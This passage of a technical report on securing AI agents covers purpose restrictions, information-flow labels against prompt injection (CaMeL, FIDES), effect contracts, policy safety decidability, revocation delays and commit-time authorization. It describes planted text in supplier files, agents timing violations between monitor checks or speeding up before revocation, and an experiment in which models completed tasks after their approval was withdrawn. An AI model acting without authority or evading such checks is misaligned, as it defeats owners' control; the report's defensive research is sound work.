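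*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if, roughly, it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. In the paper's example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. He may have wanted a better diagnosis or a fee, and the record of the transfer is the same either way. The paper's method uses a mathematical model of planning to find the best plans for the stated purpose, then compares them with what the person did. The auditor can report a violation if the actions fit none of those plans. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the same actions may also serve another purpose.

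By this test, an auditor could object if the purchasing agent opened the payroll records, since no good plan for buying toner includes them. The supplier's price list is a harder case, because an honest agent needs it and so does an agent that plans to leak it to a competitor. The method also assumes that people plan well, so an agent that plans badly and opens a useless file could look guilty. A monitor can enforce a list of files that the job plausibly needs, which limits what an agent with another purpose can read but does not check why it reads them.

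### Labels that follow the data

One way to get closer to the rule about wording is to attach a label to each piece of data and carry it forward. The label records where the data came from and who may receive it. When a program combines several values, the result takes on the restrictions of all of them. In Wei and Xiong's notation, where λ(v) is the label of value v and ⊔ combines labels:

λ(f(v₁, …, vₙ)) = λ(v₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(vₙ)

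An order that uses the confidential top price becomes confidential too, and the enforcement point can refuse to send it outside. The check needs only the current run because it is stricter than the secrecy rule. It blocks a message that depends on the secret file even if the message reveals nothing about the file.

Language models make labeling difficult because everything in a model's context can affect everything it writes. If the purchasing agent reads one confidential file, a cautious system has to label all its later output as confidential. Two systems from 2025 address this by controlling what the model reads.

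CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. The second extracts facts from untrusted text, such as a price from a supplier's file, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call. A line planted in the supplier's file can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the file. It could still make the second model report the wrong price.

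CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, which Progent also used, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on a typical task. Part of the lost performance comes from the design, because the planning model, like Conseca's policy writer, can't handle a request to do whatever an email asks.

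*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan step by step. FIDES labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and it can store an untrusted tool result in a variable without showing it to the planning model. If the agent needs a fact from the hidden text, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which limits how much an attacker can communicate to the planner. On AgentDojo, FIDES completed a broad range of tasks under its policies, but like CaMeL it has to refuse some legitimate requests whose next step depends on untrusted text.

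Labels work only within software that maintains them. Wei and Xiong note that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a standard field for them. When the purchasing agent sends an order to the supplier's server, the order loses its label unless both companies have arranged to preserve it. Someone must also have the authority to remove labels, or ordinary work gradually becomes too restricted to send to anyone.

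### Rules over effects

Another way to say more is to write rules about consequences. Wei and Xiong do this in their model AGAC (short for Agentic Access Control). An effect in AGAC consists of an action, a resource and, where they apply, the recipients and an amount. A grant contains a set C of permitted effects. For the restocking job, C might be:

C = { read(supplier files), spend(up to $500), disclose(order → order desk), disclose(receipt → bookkeeper) }

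Tools accept calls such as "send_mail", so the system uses an effect contract to translate calls into effects. For any call c, the contract κ(c) lists every effect the call could have, including effects on third parties. The enforcement point permits the call only if every listed effect is in the grant C (κ(c) ⊆ C). It refuses any call that has no contract.

Contracts can depend on a call's arguments. An email that sends an order to the order desk has the contract { disclose(order → order desk) }, which fits the grant. The contract for sending the same email to a stranger doesn't fit. If the mail service can't certify what each address implies, the contract has to cover everything that "send_mail" might do, and the system then refuses even legitimate mail to the order desk.

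AGAC also assigns each source of information a role. "Data" may affect the content of the agent's work, "evidence" may settle a choice that the grant left open, and only "authority" may change the grant. The role depends on the source, not the wording, so a supplier file remains data even if it contains the words "the owner has approved this".

Wei and Xiong's theorem that data cannot widen authority depends on this separation. Planted text can influence the agent's choice of call and arguments, but the enforcement point checks that exact call. The grant and the contracts arrive separately, with digital signatures that an attacker can't forge by planting text. Every effect the system permits therefore belongs to C, whatever the data contains.

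A tightly written grant leaves less room for misuse within it. But even if the grant fixes every argument, data can still influence how often the agent acts, in what order, and whether it stops early.

Another theorem concerns what actually happens, as opposed to what the system permits. It makes two assumptions: every contract is true, so that a call never has an effect its contract omits, and every effect passes an enforcement point that applies the check. It follows that every effect that occurs is in the grant. The proof is a chain like Zhang and Zhang's, for any effect e of a call c:

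e ∈ Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C

The enforcement point checks the last step, κ(c) ⊆ C, by comparing two lists. Nothing in the system checks the step before it, Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c), which is a factual claim about somebody's software. The theorem on data relies on the same claim for its practical value, because limiting the permitted effects is little use if calls have others. (AGAC's further theorems, on delegation, budgets and chains of enforcement points, add assumptions of their own.)

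Suppose the contract for the supplier's ordering tool lists a payment and the disclosure of the order to the supplier. The supplier then starts forwarding its customers' orders to an advertising company. Every call still passes because the contract and the grant are unchanged, but each one causes a disclosure that the firm never permitted. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a false contract breaks the guarantee silently.

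Under the proposed safeguards, each contract includes the version number of the service it describes, and the enforcement point rejects the contract if the service reports a different version. A public log records every contract, so a signer can't secretly give different contracts to different customers. But the signer is either the company that runs the service or an auditor it has authorized. A dishonest company could sign a false contract and keep reporting the old version number.

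A useful contract has to be both true and narrow. "This call may do anything" is always true, but no sensible grant would allow every possible effect, so the system would refuse the call. How feasible it is to write a useful contract depends on the tool. The firm can write one for its own mail server because it controls the server's code and settings. For the supplier's website, it has to trust the supplier's signature. For a tool that runs whatever code the agent writes, a narrow contract is true only if something else limits what the code can do, such as a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach).

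## Can anyone prove in advance that a policy is safe?

Even a tightly written grant can allow more than its owner intended, because each permitted act may change attributes, and the new values may permit acts that the policy refused before. An owner can ask three questions about a policy, and they differ greatly in difficulty:

| Question | In the restocking job | Can an algorithm answer it? |
|---|---|---|
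| Does the policy permit this request now? | May the agent pay $180 for paper? | yes, quickly |
| Do two policies permit the same requests? | Does the new payment rule allow anything that the old one refused? | yes, if the policy language allows for it |
| Could a subject ever obtain a certain right? | Could the agent ever become able to mail a stranger? | not for every policy |

The last question is the safety problem. It matters most to an owner who plans to leave an agent alone for a week.

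### Questions about a fixed policy

To answer a single request, a decision point only has to check each rule against the current attribute values. *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce, 2006) gives the work for one subject and one object as O(|P| × |C|), which means it grows at most in proportion to the number of different tests multiplied by the number of policies.

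Comparing two policies is harder because nobody can try every possible request. Cedar, the policy language used by AWS's agent gateway, has a "symbolic compiler" that turns policies into a logical formula. To compare an old policy with a new one, it produces a formula that is true for any request that one policy permits and the other refuses. A solver then searches for a specific request that makes the formula true.

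*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list application. One rule lets everybody create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer replaces the two with a single rule. The solver compares the old and new policies and finds that Aaron, an intern, can no longer see his own lists, because the new rule excludes interns from both actions. Limiting that exclusion to list creation fixes the mistake. Progent's solver compares policies in only one direction, checking whether a revised policy permits anything new.

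The translation is sound, so if the solver reports no difference, there is none. It is complete, so every difference the solver reports is real. It is also decidable, so an algorithm exists that always reaches an answer. Cedar's designers had to restrict the language to achieve all three. Policies have no general loops and no side effects, and the compiler avoids statements about all objects at once. For example, it applies the rule that no group may contain itself only to the groups that matter to the question.

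In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translation and solving together took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that five analyses from an AWS service are sound and complete. On eight example applications, each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

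One difficulty in these proofs was that a solver can return an example that cannot exist in Cedar. Torlak describes a policy that lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The solver's example of a request permitted by this policy made the category "All" its own ancestor. Completeness requires a valid example, so the software has to repair the solver's answer, and the proof has to show that the repair always works.

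The proofs cover a model of Cedar written in Lean, but applications run a separate implementation written in Rust. AWS tests the two against each other on large numbers of random inputs, which gives strong evidence, but not proof, that they agree. Evaluation errors are another risk. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, the system ignores a policy that causes an error, so if a "forbid" rule fails this way, a call it should have blocked may go through. Cedar's validator catches most such errors before deployment by checking policies against a description of the application's data.

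A sample question from AWS for these tools is whether a policy could "ever allow someone who isn't the owner to view a resource." The solver checks every possible combination of attribute values. If none allows it, the answer remains "no" as long as nobody edits the policy. But a "yes" may depend on a combination that can never occur. For example, the solver might find that the purchasing agent could approve its own orders if it had the office manager's role. To find out whether the agent could ever get that role, the firm has to consider which actions change roles and in what order they might happen.

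### Why no algorithm solves the general problem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stated the safety problem for the access matrix in 1976. In their model, a fixed list of commands changes the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Informally, they called a system safe if it let people keep their own objects "under control". They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right could reach someone who should not have it.

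Zhang and colleagues proved the same for the form of UCON that checks authorizations before use. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary one can. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of moves. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its accepting state.

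For any such machine, they build a UCON policy that imitates it:

| Part of the machine | Part of the UCON system |
|---|---|
| a cell of the tape | an object |
| the symbol in the cell | an attribute called "cell" |
| the head's position and the machine's current state | an attribute called "state", empty except where the head is |
| the order of the cells | an attribute called "parent", which holds another object's identity |
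| the last cell used so far | an attribute called "end" |
| one line in the table of moves | a rule that tests these attributes and updates them |
| more tape | a rule that creates an object |

The policy grants a particular right only if the machine reaches its accepting state. An algorithm that could determine whether anyone would ever receive that right could therefore determine whether the machine would ever accept, which no algorithm can do.

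The construction needs an unlimited supply of new objects, plus attributes that can link them. An agent has both if it can start sub-agents and each sub-agent has a record of which agent created it.

### Limits that make it solvable

If every attribute has a finite list of values and no rule creates anything, the system has a finite number of states. Zhang and colleagues show that an algorithm can start from the present state, follow every permitted act, and search for a state in which the subject has the right. The algorithm always finishes, but it may take a very long time because the number of states can be huge. For example, ten objects with twelve possible settings each have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, joint states.

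They also solve a case with limited creation. Each creation must change the creator's attributes, and the creator must never return to a set of attribute values from which it has already created something. The new object must also differ from its creator in a way that prevents an endless line of descendants. Their example is a music CD licensed for ten copies. Each copy lowers the count by one, no rule raises it, and the copies have no license of their own. An agent that may start ten sub-agents fits the same pattern if those sub-agents cannot start any of their own.

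Rajkumar and Sandhu removed the limits on creation in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains* (2016). Suppose every sub-agent has three attributes: whether it is working or idle, whether it may use the network, and whether its risk is low, medium or high. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 kinds of sub-agent. Even if there are a million sub-agents, the rules test only attributes, so they treat all sub-agents of the same kind alike.

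An act in this model involves either a subject and an object or a subject that creates something. There are 12² = 144 ordered pairs of kinds and 12 kinds of possible creator, which makes 156 cases. The safety question is then whether the system can ever reach a case that allows the right. Rajkumar and Sandhu search outward one act at a time and collect the cases they find. They argue that once a step adds no new case, no later step will, so 156 steps are always enough.

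That stopping rule can end the check too early, because an act can also form a new pair with a third agent that took no part in it. Suppose a coordinator counts in binary with the on/off flags of three sub-agents, and a right opens when the count overflows. The 11th and 12th acts produce no new pair, but the 13th does, and the right opens after the 14th. With 20 numbered flags, the right opens after about 2.1 million acts, while the formula in the proof allows for fewer than 800,000. A checker that stopped at the formula's limit would wrongly report that the policy was safe.

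The conclusion that this case is decidable still holds, but for a different reason. Agents of the same kind are interchangeable, so the state of the system is just twelve numbers, the count of each kind. Every act raises some of these numbers and lowers others. This makes the system a Petri net, a standard model of processes that run in parallel. Algorithms have long existed for deciding whether a Petri net can reach a state with at least a given number of items of each kind.

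Although the problem is decidable, solving it may not be practical. Rajkumar and Sandhu also prove that it is PSpace-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. They found an efficient procedure only for a very restricted model with on/off attributes and tight limits on updates.

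*Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a system that assigns attributes through groups. Even determining which attributes a user could acquire is PSpace-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. In the paper's example, a rule gives a graduate student access to room 1.02 only if the student doesn't have access to room 2.01. A student can still end up with access to both by getting room 1.02 first, if an administrator later gives room 2.01 to a group whose access the student inherits. Gupta and Sandhu found fast algorithms for some restricted sets of rules.

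Many ordinary systems do have finite attributes. Ahmed and Sandhu show this in *Safety of ABACα Is Decidable* for a basic form of ABAC that can express the traditional access-control models. Each process has an attribute that names the user who created it. That attribute is finite because only human users create processes and the analysis treats the list of users as fixed. In the same way, "the employee this sub-agent works for" has finitely many values, but "the agent that created this sub-agent" does not if agents can keep creating agents.

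### Strings and identifiers

A single attribute with infinitely many possible values can be enough to make the safety problem undecidable, even if nothing creates new objects. *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains* (Rajkumar and Sandhu, 2020) shows this with Post's correspondence problem. In that puzzle, the goal is to choose pairs of strings from a list, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together.

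The puzzle with pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b) has a solution. Using the first pair and then the second gives a + bb = abb from the first strings and ab + b = abb from the second strings. This puzzle is easy because it has only two short pairs, but no algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

To turn the puzzle into a policy, give the subject and the object one string attribute each, both empty at first. Each pair becomes a rule that lets the subject act and then adds the pair's first string to the subject's attribute and its second string to the object's. One more rule grants the protected right if the two attributes are equal and not empty:

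| Act | Subject's string | Object's string | Right open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (empty) | (empty) | no |
| use pair (a, ab) | a | ab | no |
| use pair (bb, b) | abb | abb | yes |

A subject can obtain the right exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A firm is unlikely to write such a policy on purpose, but an attribute that stores a growing history of calls can also take infinitely many values. The purchasing agent's budget is less of a problem because a balance between zero and $500, measured in cents, has 50,001 possible values.

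Identifiers are more useful than arbitrary strings and harder to avoid. A system with unlimited objects needs unlimited identifiers, and a rule that links two objects needs an attribute that stores identifiers. Rajkumar and Sandhu point out that without such links, a system can't enforce a policy under which a parent process gives some of its privileges to a child and later takes them back. In one of the simple cases that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had solved, each command performs a single operation, so it can't link a creator to what it creates.

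In the 2020 model, every attribute stores an identifier. Rules can test whether an attribute is empty and whether two attributes match, and once an attribute has a value, it never changes. The model can still limit how many times a right is used by providing a fixed number of empty slots. For example, a student whose record has two empty slots for a new advisor can change advisor twice, because each change fills one slot. A rule can also require two different examiners for each exam by comparing the second examiner with the first.

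Rajkumar and Sandhu's proof that safety is decidable in this model has the same gap as the earlier one. It tracks which combinations of the rules' conditions some pair of objects can satisfy, and assumes the search can stop after a step that adds no new combination. Suppose 100 agents form a line, and each stores the identifier of the next. One rule lets an agent with a pass copy it to the next agent, and another gives the last agent a protected right once it has the pass. For these two rules, the paper's formula limits the search to at most 46 steps, however long the line is, but the pass takes 99 steps to get from the first agent to the last.

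Here the conclusion itself appears to be wrong. Write-once attributes can't be overwritten the way a machine overwrites its tape, but a policy can create a new object for every cell at every step. Each new object can store links to its neighbors and to the cell it replaces, and the identifiers of a few fixed objects can serve as the tape's symbols. This builds the machine's entire history without changing any value. Until someone repairs the proof or adds further restrictions, owners should not rely on this class of policies being decidable.

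The paper's other main theorem doesn't depend on that proof. If the model gains a single attribute whose value rules may change freely within a finite list, safety becomes undecidable. Rajkumar and Sandhu prove this from the halting problem, the question of whether a given machine ever stops.

### What this means for sub-agents

A firm might reasonably adopt the rule that a sub-agent acts only for its creator, and only while its risk is low:

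allowed(s, o, act) ⇒ creator(s) = owner(o) and risk(s) = low

Here s is the sub-agent, o is a piece of work, and owner(o) is the agent that needs it done. The first test compares identifiers, and the second checks an attribute that has a few possible values and changes during use. No general algorithm exists for checking the safety of policies that combine these two kinds of test, as this rule does. A long chain of sub-agents, each linked to its creator, can serve as a Turing machine's tape, with each sub-agent's risk level as the symbol in a cell.

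Rechecking a permission during use makes safety even harder to analyze. Zhang and colleagues treated each use as a single step, with no overlap between uses, and left ongoing authorization for later work. Rajkumar and Sandhu recount that a 2009 paper proved safety decidable for one form of ongoing authorization, in systems that cannot create subjects or objects. A 2012 paper extended this result to systems that can create passive objects, such as files, but not active subjects, such as processes. Neither result covers an agent that starts sub-agents during a session.

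In 2020 Rajkumar and Sandhu still listed ongoing authorization as an open area. They noted that their 2016 method would not apply to it directly, because a single use can create any number of new objects and may never end.

Model checking can cover ongoing rules if the system is finite. A model checker explores every state the system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in each one. *Dynamic Analysis of Usage Control Policies* (Elrakaiby and Pang, 2014) applies this to policies with obligations and revocation. Its example is a movie player whose users must accept the terms within two minutes of asking to play a movie and pay within three. Most users must also keep an advertisement window open while they watch, and the player stops the movie if they close it.

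One test checks whether people can fulfill the obligations that the policy gives them. Suppose the firm's toner order needs the manager's approval, but another rule blocks the manager's account whenever the alert level is high. Each rule looks reasonable alone. A model checker would find the state in which the order needs an approval that nobody is allowed to give. Another test looks for ongoing obligations that nobody can ever violate, since these have no effect.

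The time this takes grows linearly with the number of states, but each added attribute multiplies that number. Elrakaiby and Pang left it to later research to make the method work on realistic systems.

### Proving one policy at a time

If a class of policies is undecidable, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every policy in it, whether that policy is safe. The class can still contain many policies that are easy to prove safe.

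The sub-agent rule is an example. Suppose the system sets "creator" when a sub-agent starts and "owner" when a piece of work starts, no rule ever changes either value, and the system never reuses an identifier. Then a sub-agent that fails the first test for a piece of work will always fail it, because both values being compared are fixed. This proves that no sub-agent can ever act for anyone but its creator, however many sub-agents there are.

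The risk test is harder to reason about. It guarantees that the system refuses a sub-agent whose recorded risk is high at that moment. But the owner may also want to know whether a high-risk sub-agent could get back to low, and that depends on every rule that changes risk. The proof is short if only the bookkeeper can lower risk. It no longer works if sub-agents can vouch for one another, because a long series of harmless-looking acts might clear a sub-agent that nobody meant to clear.

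Li and Tripunitara show in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that safety can be decidable when owners decide who may use their objects. For a classic scheme by Graham and Denning, in which owners grant, transfer and delete rights by fixed commands, they give an algorithm that decides safety in time that grows with the cube of the input size. Researchers had mistakenly repeated that safety is undecidable in all such owner-controlled systems because it is undecidable in the Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman model, but that model can also describe systems that work quite differently.

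Another approach is to limit the safety questions instead of the systems. *On the Decidability of the Safety Problem for Access Control Policies* introduces a logic for writing safety requirements and shows that an algorithm can check any requirement written in a useful part of that logic.

The firm could also cap the number of sub-agents. With at most five, "creator" has only six possible values, the purchasing agent and the five sub-agents. Each sub-agent is then either not yet created or in one of 12 × 6 = 72 settings, so there are at most 73⁵, or about 2.1 billion, joint states. This number is finite, and many of these states can never arise. Tracking the budget to the cent would multiply the total by 50,001, so the firm would do better to analyze the budget separately or in larger steps.

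The cap has to count every sub-agent created during the task, including those that have finished. If it limited only how many run at once, the system would have to either keep creating new identifiers indefinitely or reuse old ones. Reusing an identifier is dangerous because the finished sub-agent's work would appear to belong to the new one. Zhang and colleagues forbid identifier reuse for all objects in their model.

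A proof of safety also depends on which subjects the analyst trusts. Li and Tripunitara leave out any change that a trusted subject initiates, because they assume trusted subjects behave well. If the firm's analysis treats the office manager as trusted, it leaves out every case in which the manager adds an address to the agent's grant. The proof can then be correct that the agent could never get a certain right by itself, even though the agent can gain that right by persuading the manager to add an address.

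Run-time checks still work when safety is undecidable, because each one only has to evaluate a single request. But they enforce the policy as written, so if a series of permitted acts gives an agent a right the owner never intended, the enforcement point will let the agent use it.

The most important limits should therefore depend as little as possible on anything the agent can change. If a Cedar rule forbids mail to all but two fixed addresses, one query to the solver can confirm that no change in the attributes will allow mail to any other address. If the rule instead looks up an address in the supplier files, the solver will return a counterexample in which those files contain a stranger's address.

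## Revocation and the gap between check and effect

Run-time checks and safety proofs both assume that the system has current information. In the formal UCON model it always does, because every update takes effect instantly. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that a real update may arrive late or fail, and they leave those cases to ordinary logging and recovery. In a running system, an agent can act many times after its owner withdraws a permission but before the withdrawal takes effect.

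Suppose the office manager closes the restocking task at 2:00. If the decision point is still using a task status it fetched at 1:55, it will approve a payment at 2:03 because of a stale attribute. Fetching the status again for every request narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The decision point could read "open" one second before the manager closes the task, and the payment service could charge the account one second after. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the status changed between the check and the action that relied on it.

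*Access and Usage Control in Grid* (Lazouski, 2011) analyzes how such delays affect UCON. In grid computing, organizations lend one another computers for jobs that may run for days, so a monitor often depends on attributes that another organization keeps. The monitor can request a value (pull), or the other organization can send each change as it happens (push).

In one of Lazouski's examples, a user may keep a session only while in location B or C. The user is in B at time 6, moves to C at 40, to A at 50, and back to C at 60. A monitor that pulls only the values from times 6 and 60 gets two permitted locations and lets the session run to its end at 80. If the source pushes changes instead, the update about the move to A takes four time units to arrive, and the monitor ends the session at 54. By his definition, enforcement is exactly correct if the source pushes every change and delivery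 and decision both take no time, a condition no real network meets.

### How many actions slip through

Suppose a system checks every D seconds whether an agent still has its permission, a negative answer takes d seconds to reach the enforcement point, and the agent takes r actions a second. A revocation can fall anywhere between two checks, so on average it waits D/2 seconds for the next check and then d seconds more. The average number of further actions is therefore:

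r(D/2 + d)

With a check every 60 seconds, a delay of 2 seconds and 2 actions a second, the agent takes an average of 2 × (30 + 2) = 64 actions after revocation. In the worst case, the revocation comes just after a check, and the agent takes 2 × (60 + 2) = 124 further actions. Two actions a second is fast for a model that chooses each call but slow for a script that the agent has started. At 50 actions a second, the average would be 1,600.

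The same reasoning gives the exposure for other methods, again at 2 actions a second:

| Method | Average further actions | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Check every 60 seconds, with a 2-second delay | 64 | 124 |
| Token that lasts an hour, with no other check | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Token that lasts five minutes, with no other check | 300 | 600 |
| Pushed notice that arrives after 2 seconds | 4 | 4, unless the notice gets lost |
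| Check in the same step as the effect | 0 | 0 |

Short-lived tokens are the simplest of these revocation methods because nobody has to notify the enforcement point. The owner refuses to renew the token, and it expires.

The table counts actions and doesn't measure the damage they do. If the purchasing agent has $100 left, 64 further payments can spend at most $100 in total, as long as the payment service checks the balance each time. Outgoing mail has no similar balance to check, and one message may be enough to do the harm. The formula is also based on a steady pace, but an agent that expects to lose its permission could act faster.

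### Pushed events

Pushed notices now have a standard form. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops online identity standards, approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) that September. The framework carries signed messages from a transmitter, such as a company's login service, to receivers, such as the applications its staff use.

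*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight events that the messages can carry, including a revoked session, a change to a fact recorded in a token, and a change in a subject's risk level. The subject can be a person or software. The firm's login service could therefore send a "session revoked" event when the manager closes the task, and the tool gateway could refuse the agent's next call.

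A message can record both when the revocation happened and when the transmitter issued the notice, so a receiver can measure part of the delay. In the specification's sample message, the two times are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent taking 2 actions a second could take 336 more during such a delay.

Using the standard does not guarantee speed. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out what products must support to work together. The July draft lets a receiver choose between push and polling, defaults to polling otherwise, and sets no deadline for delivery. A product can also conform by supporting just one of three uses, so it might report changes in a laptop's security status but not revoked sessions. The draft defines a short-lived token as one that lasts no more than 60 minutes. That definition applies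 to the tokens receivers use to manage their event streams, but an agent's token that lasted as long would allow the thousands of actions in the table.

The profile is not yet final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review.

A receiver also can't tell whether a notice was lost or none was sent. Receivers can ask the transmitter for a test event, so the firm's gateway could request one every minute and suspend the agent if none arrives. The firm could also combine pushed notices with five-minute tokens, which would limit the delay caused by a lost notice to five minutes.

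### Deciding on values that may be out of date

Even a pushed value is slightly old when it arrives. Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues (2013), in *Cost-Effective Enforcement of Access and Usage Control Policies Under Uncertainties*, have the monitor estimate how far the recorded values may differ from the real ones, and they put a cost on each kind of mistake. The monitor can let someone continue who should have lost access, or cut off someone who is entitled to it. Lazouski's thesis shows the calculation with these example values:

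| | Policy is satisfied | Policy is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 20 | −100 |
| Deny or revoke | −5 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the policy is satisfied, allowing use is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) on average, and denying it is worth −5p + 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 110/135, or about 0.81, so the monitor allows use only when p is above that level.

In one example, a user needs a good reputation to start a new job, but the system updates the reputation only when a job finishes. Each job has a 60 percent chance of ending well. A user with the top reputation and two jobs still running has an 84 percent chance of qualifying once they finish, so the monitor allows another job. With four jobs running, the chance falls to 76 percent, and the monitor denies the request. The same problem arises when an agent has several unfinished tool calls.

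The monitor can also use the threshold to schedule checks, because it needs a fresh value only when p has fallen to the threshold. Suppose tasks like the restocking job stay open for ten hours on average, and the owner is equally likely to close an open task at any moment. The probability that a task is still open after t hours is e^(−t/10), which falls to the threshold of 0.81 after about two hours. If the loss from wrongly allowing an action is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.9975, and the next check is due after 90 seconds.

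The method requires an owner to decide how bad each mistake would be, which an arbitrary 60-second interval does not. But Lazouski acknowledges that the costs and probabilities are hard to obtain. Uncertainty also accumulates over a long session. If each reading has a 99 percent chance of being right, the probability that all were right falls below the threshold at the 21st reading. A monitor that applied the rule to the whole session would then revoke access even though every reading had been favorable.

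The more serious weakness for agents is that the method treats changes as random. An agent that knows the schedule can break a rule just after one check and comply again before the next.

### Checking at the moment of effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes an alternative that leaves no gap, called commit-time authorization. The service that carries out an act checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step that makes the effect permanent. For example, it might lock the record, check the approval, make the change and then release the lock. A revocation comes either before this step, in which case the service refuses the act, or after it, when the change has already been made.

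Many services already check at this point that the record hasn't changed since the agent read it, but this check can miss a revoked approval. In Santos-Grueiro's opening example, an agent prepares a software release, and the owner then revokes its only approval. The software and its destination haven't changed, so the check passes and the release goes out.

Commit-time authorization instead requires a complete justification with up to five parts. The grant and the binding are always necessary, while the policy decides which of the others apply:

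| Part | What the service checks | In the restocking job |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | a live approval covers this exact effect | the manager's approval of the $220 toner order still stands |
| Premises | the facts behind the approval are still current | the supplier's quote hasn't changed since the manager read it |
| Dependencies | everything that had to come first is finished | the bookkeeper has confirmed the supplier's account number |
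| Binding | the request matches what the owner approved | the supplier, goods and amount are the same |
| Eligibility | this run of the agent may still act | the task is open, and no newer run has replaced this one |

Each part of a justification is a signed statement from whoever is responsible for the fact. The agent can pass a reference to the justification but can't write or alter the statements. Shajari's authority epoch, which rejects approvals issued before the last change in authority, is a narrower check of the same kind.

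### Why current facts can still add up to nothing

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket whose version number rises whenever somebody changes it:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when the owner approved the change | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | yes | no, the owner revoked it |
| Is that version still current? | no, the ticket is now at version 8 | yes |

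A service that checks the parts separately will find a live approval, number 3, and a current version, from number 4. Both statements are genuine and up to date, so the service makes the change, even though the owner has revoked the only approval for version 8.

The error lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. The service should require the first of these and instead accepts the second:

there is a justification J such that, for every part, J's statement holds

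for every part, there is a justification J whose statement holds

To prevent this pooling, every statement identifies the justification it belongs to, and the service rejects any mix of statements from different justifications. A valid justification still counts when another is outdated. If a second manager approves the change at version 8, the change can go ahead even though approvals 3 and 4 failed. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases built to produce it, so there is no evidence yet that it has caused harm in a deployed product.

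A single indivisible step is straightforward if one service holds both the approval and the record. If the manager's approval is in one system and the payment account is in another, neither system can lock both. In that case, the approval service can issue a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact effect that expires after a short time. This reopens a small gap, because the reservation can still be used after the approval is revoked. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was valid until 12, and the owner revoked the approval at 11. The receiving service still accepted the reservation at 12 and refused it at 13.

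### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove three main results about a model of this design:

1. The selection step accepts only a complete justification whose parts belong together.
2. Every effect had a valid justification at the moment it occurred, even if owners revoked approvals or changed records between steps.
3. A reservation works only once, and only for the effect it names.

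The second result assumes that every protected change goes through the checking service and that the check and the change happen in one step. If the policy also requires a premise, the issuers are honest, and no two justifications share an identifier, every accepted change has a live approval for the current version of the record. An issuer that attached version 8 to approval 3 would defeat the check.

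The Lean files include 20 counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. In one, a system reuses an earlier decision after a revocation and allows an unauthorized change. The proofs do not show that the Python programs used in the experiments match the model, that a policy lists every fact that matters, or that the system recovers correctly from a crash.

### Approvals that did not fit the act

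Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have voided it. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval to run a script still applied after someone rewrote the script.

In the other 12 advisories, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Cursor showed users a command without its arguments. Claude Code let a plugin approved at one exact version load from a different version with the same name. Faster revocation would not have helped, because nobody had revoked anything. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each flaw is in other products.

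### Do agents respect a revocation by themselves?

Five models carried out 18 tasks in which an agent had to change records held by a service. Their instructions permitted a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind the approval, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool with which it could ask for the current status. The table shows how many runs, out of 36, ended with the agent completing the task without authority:

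| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
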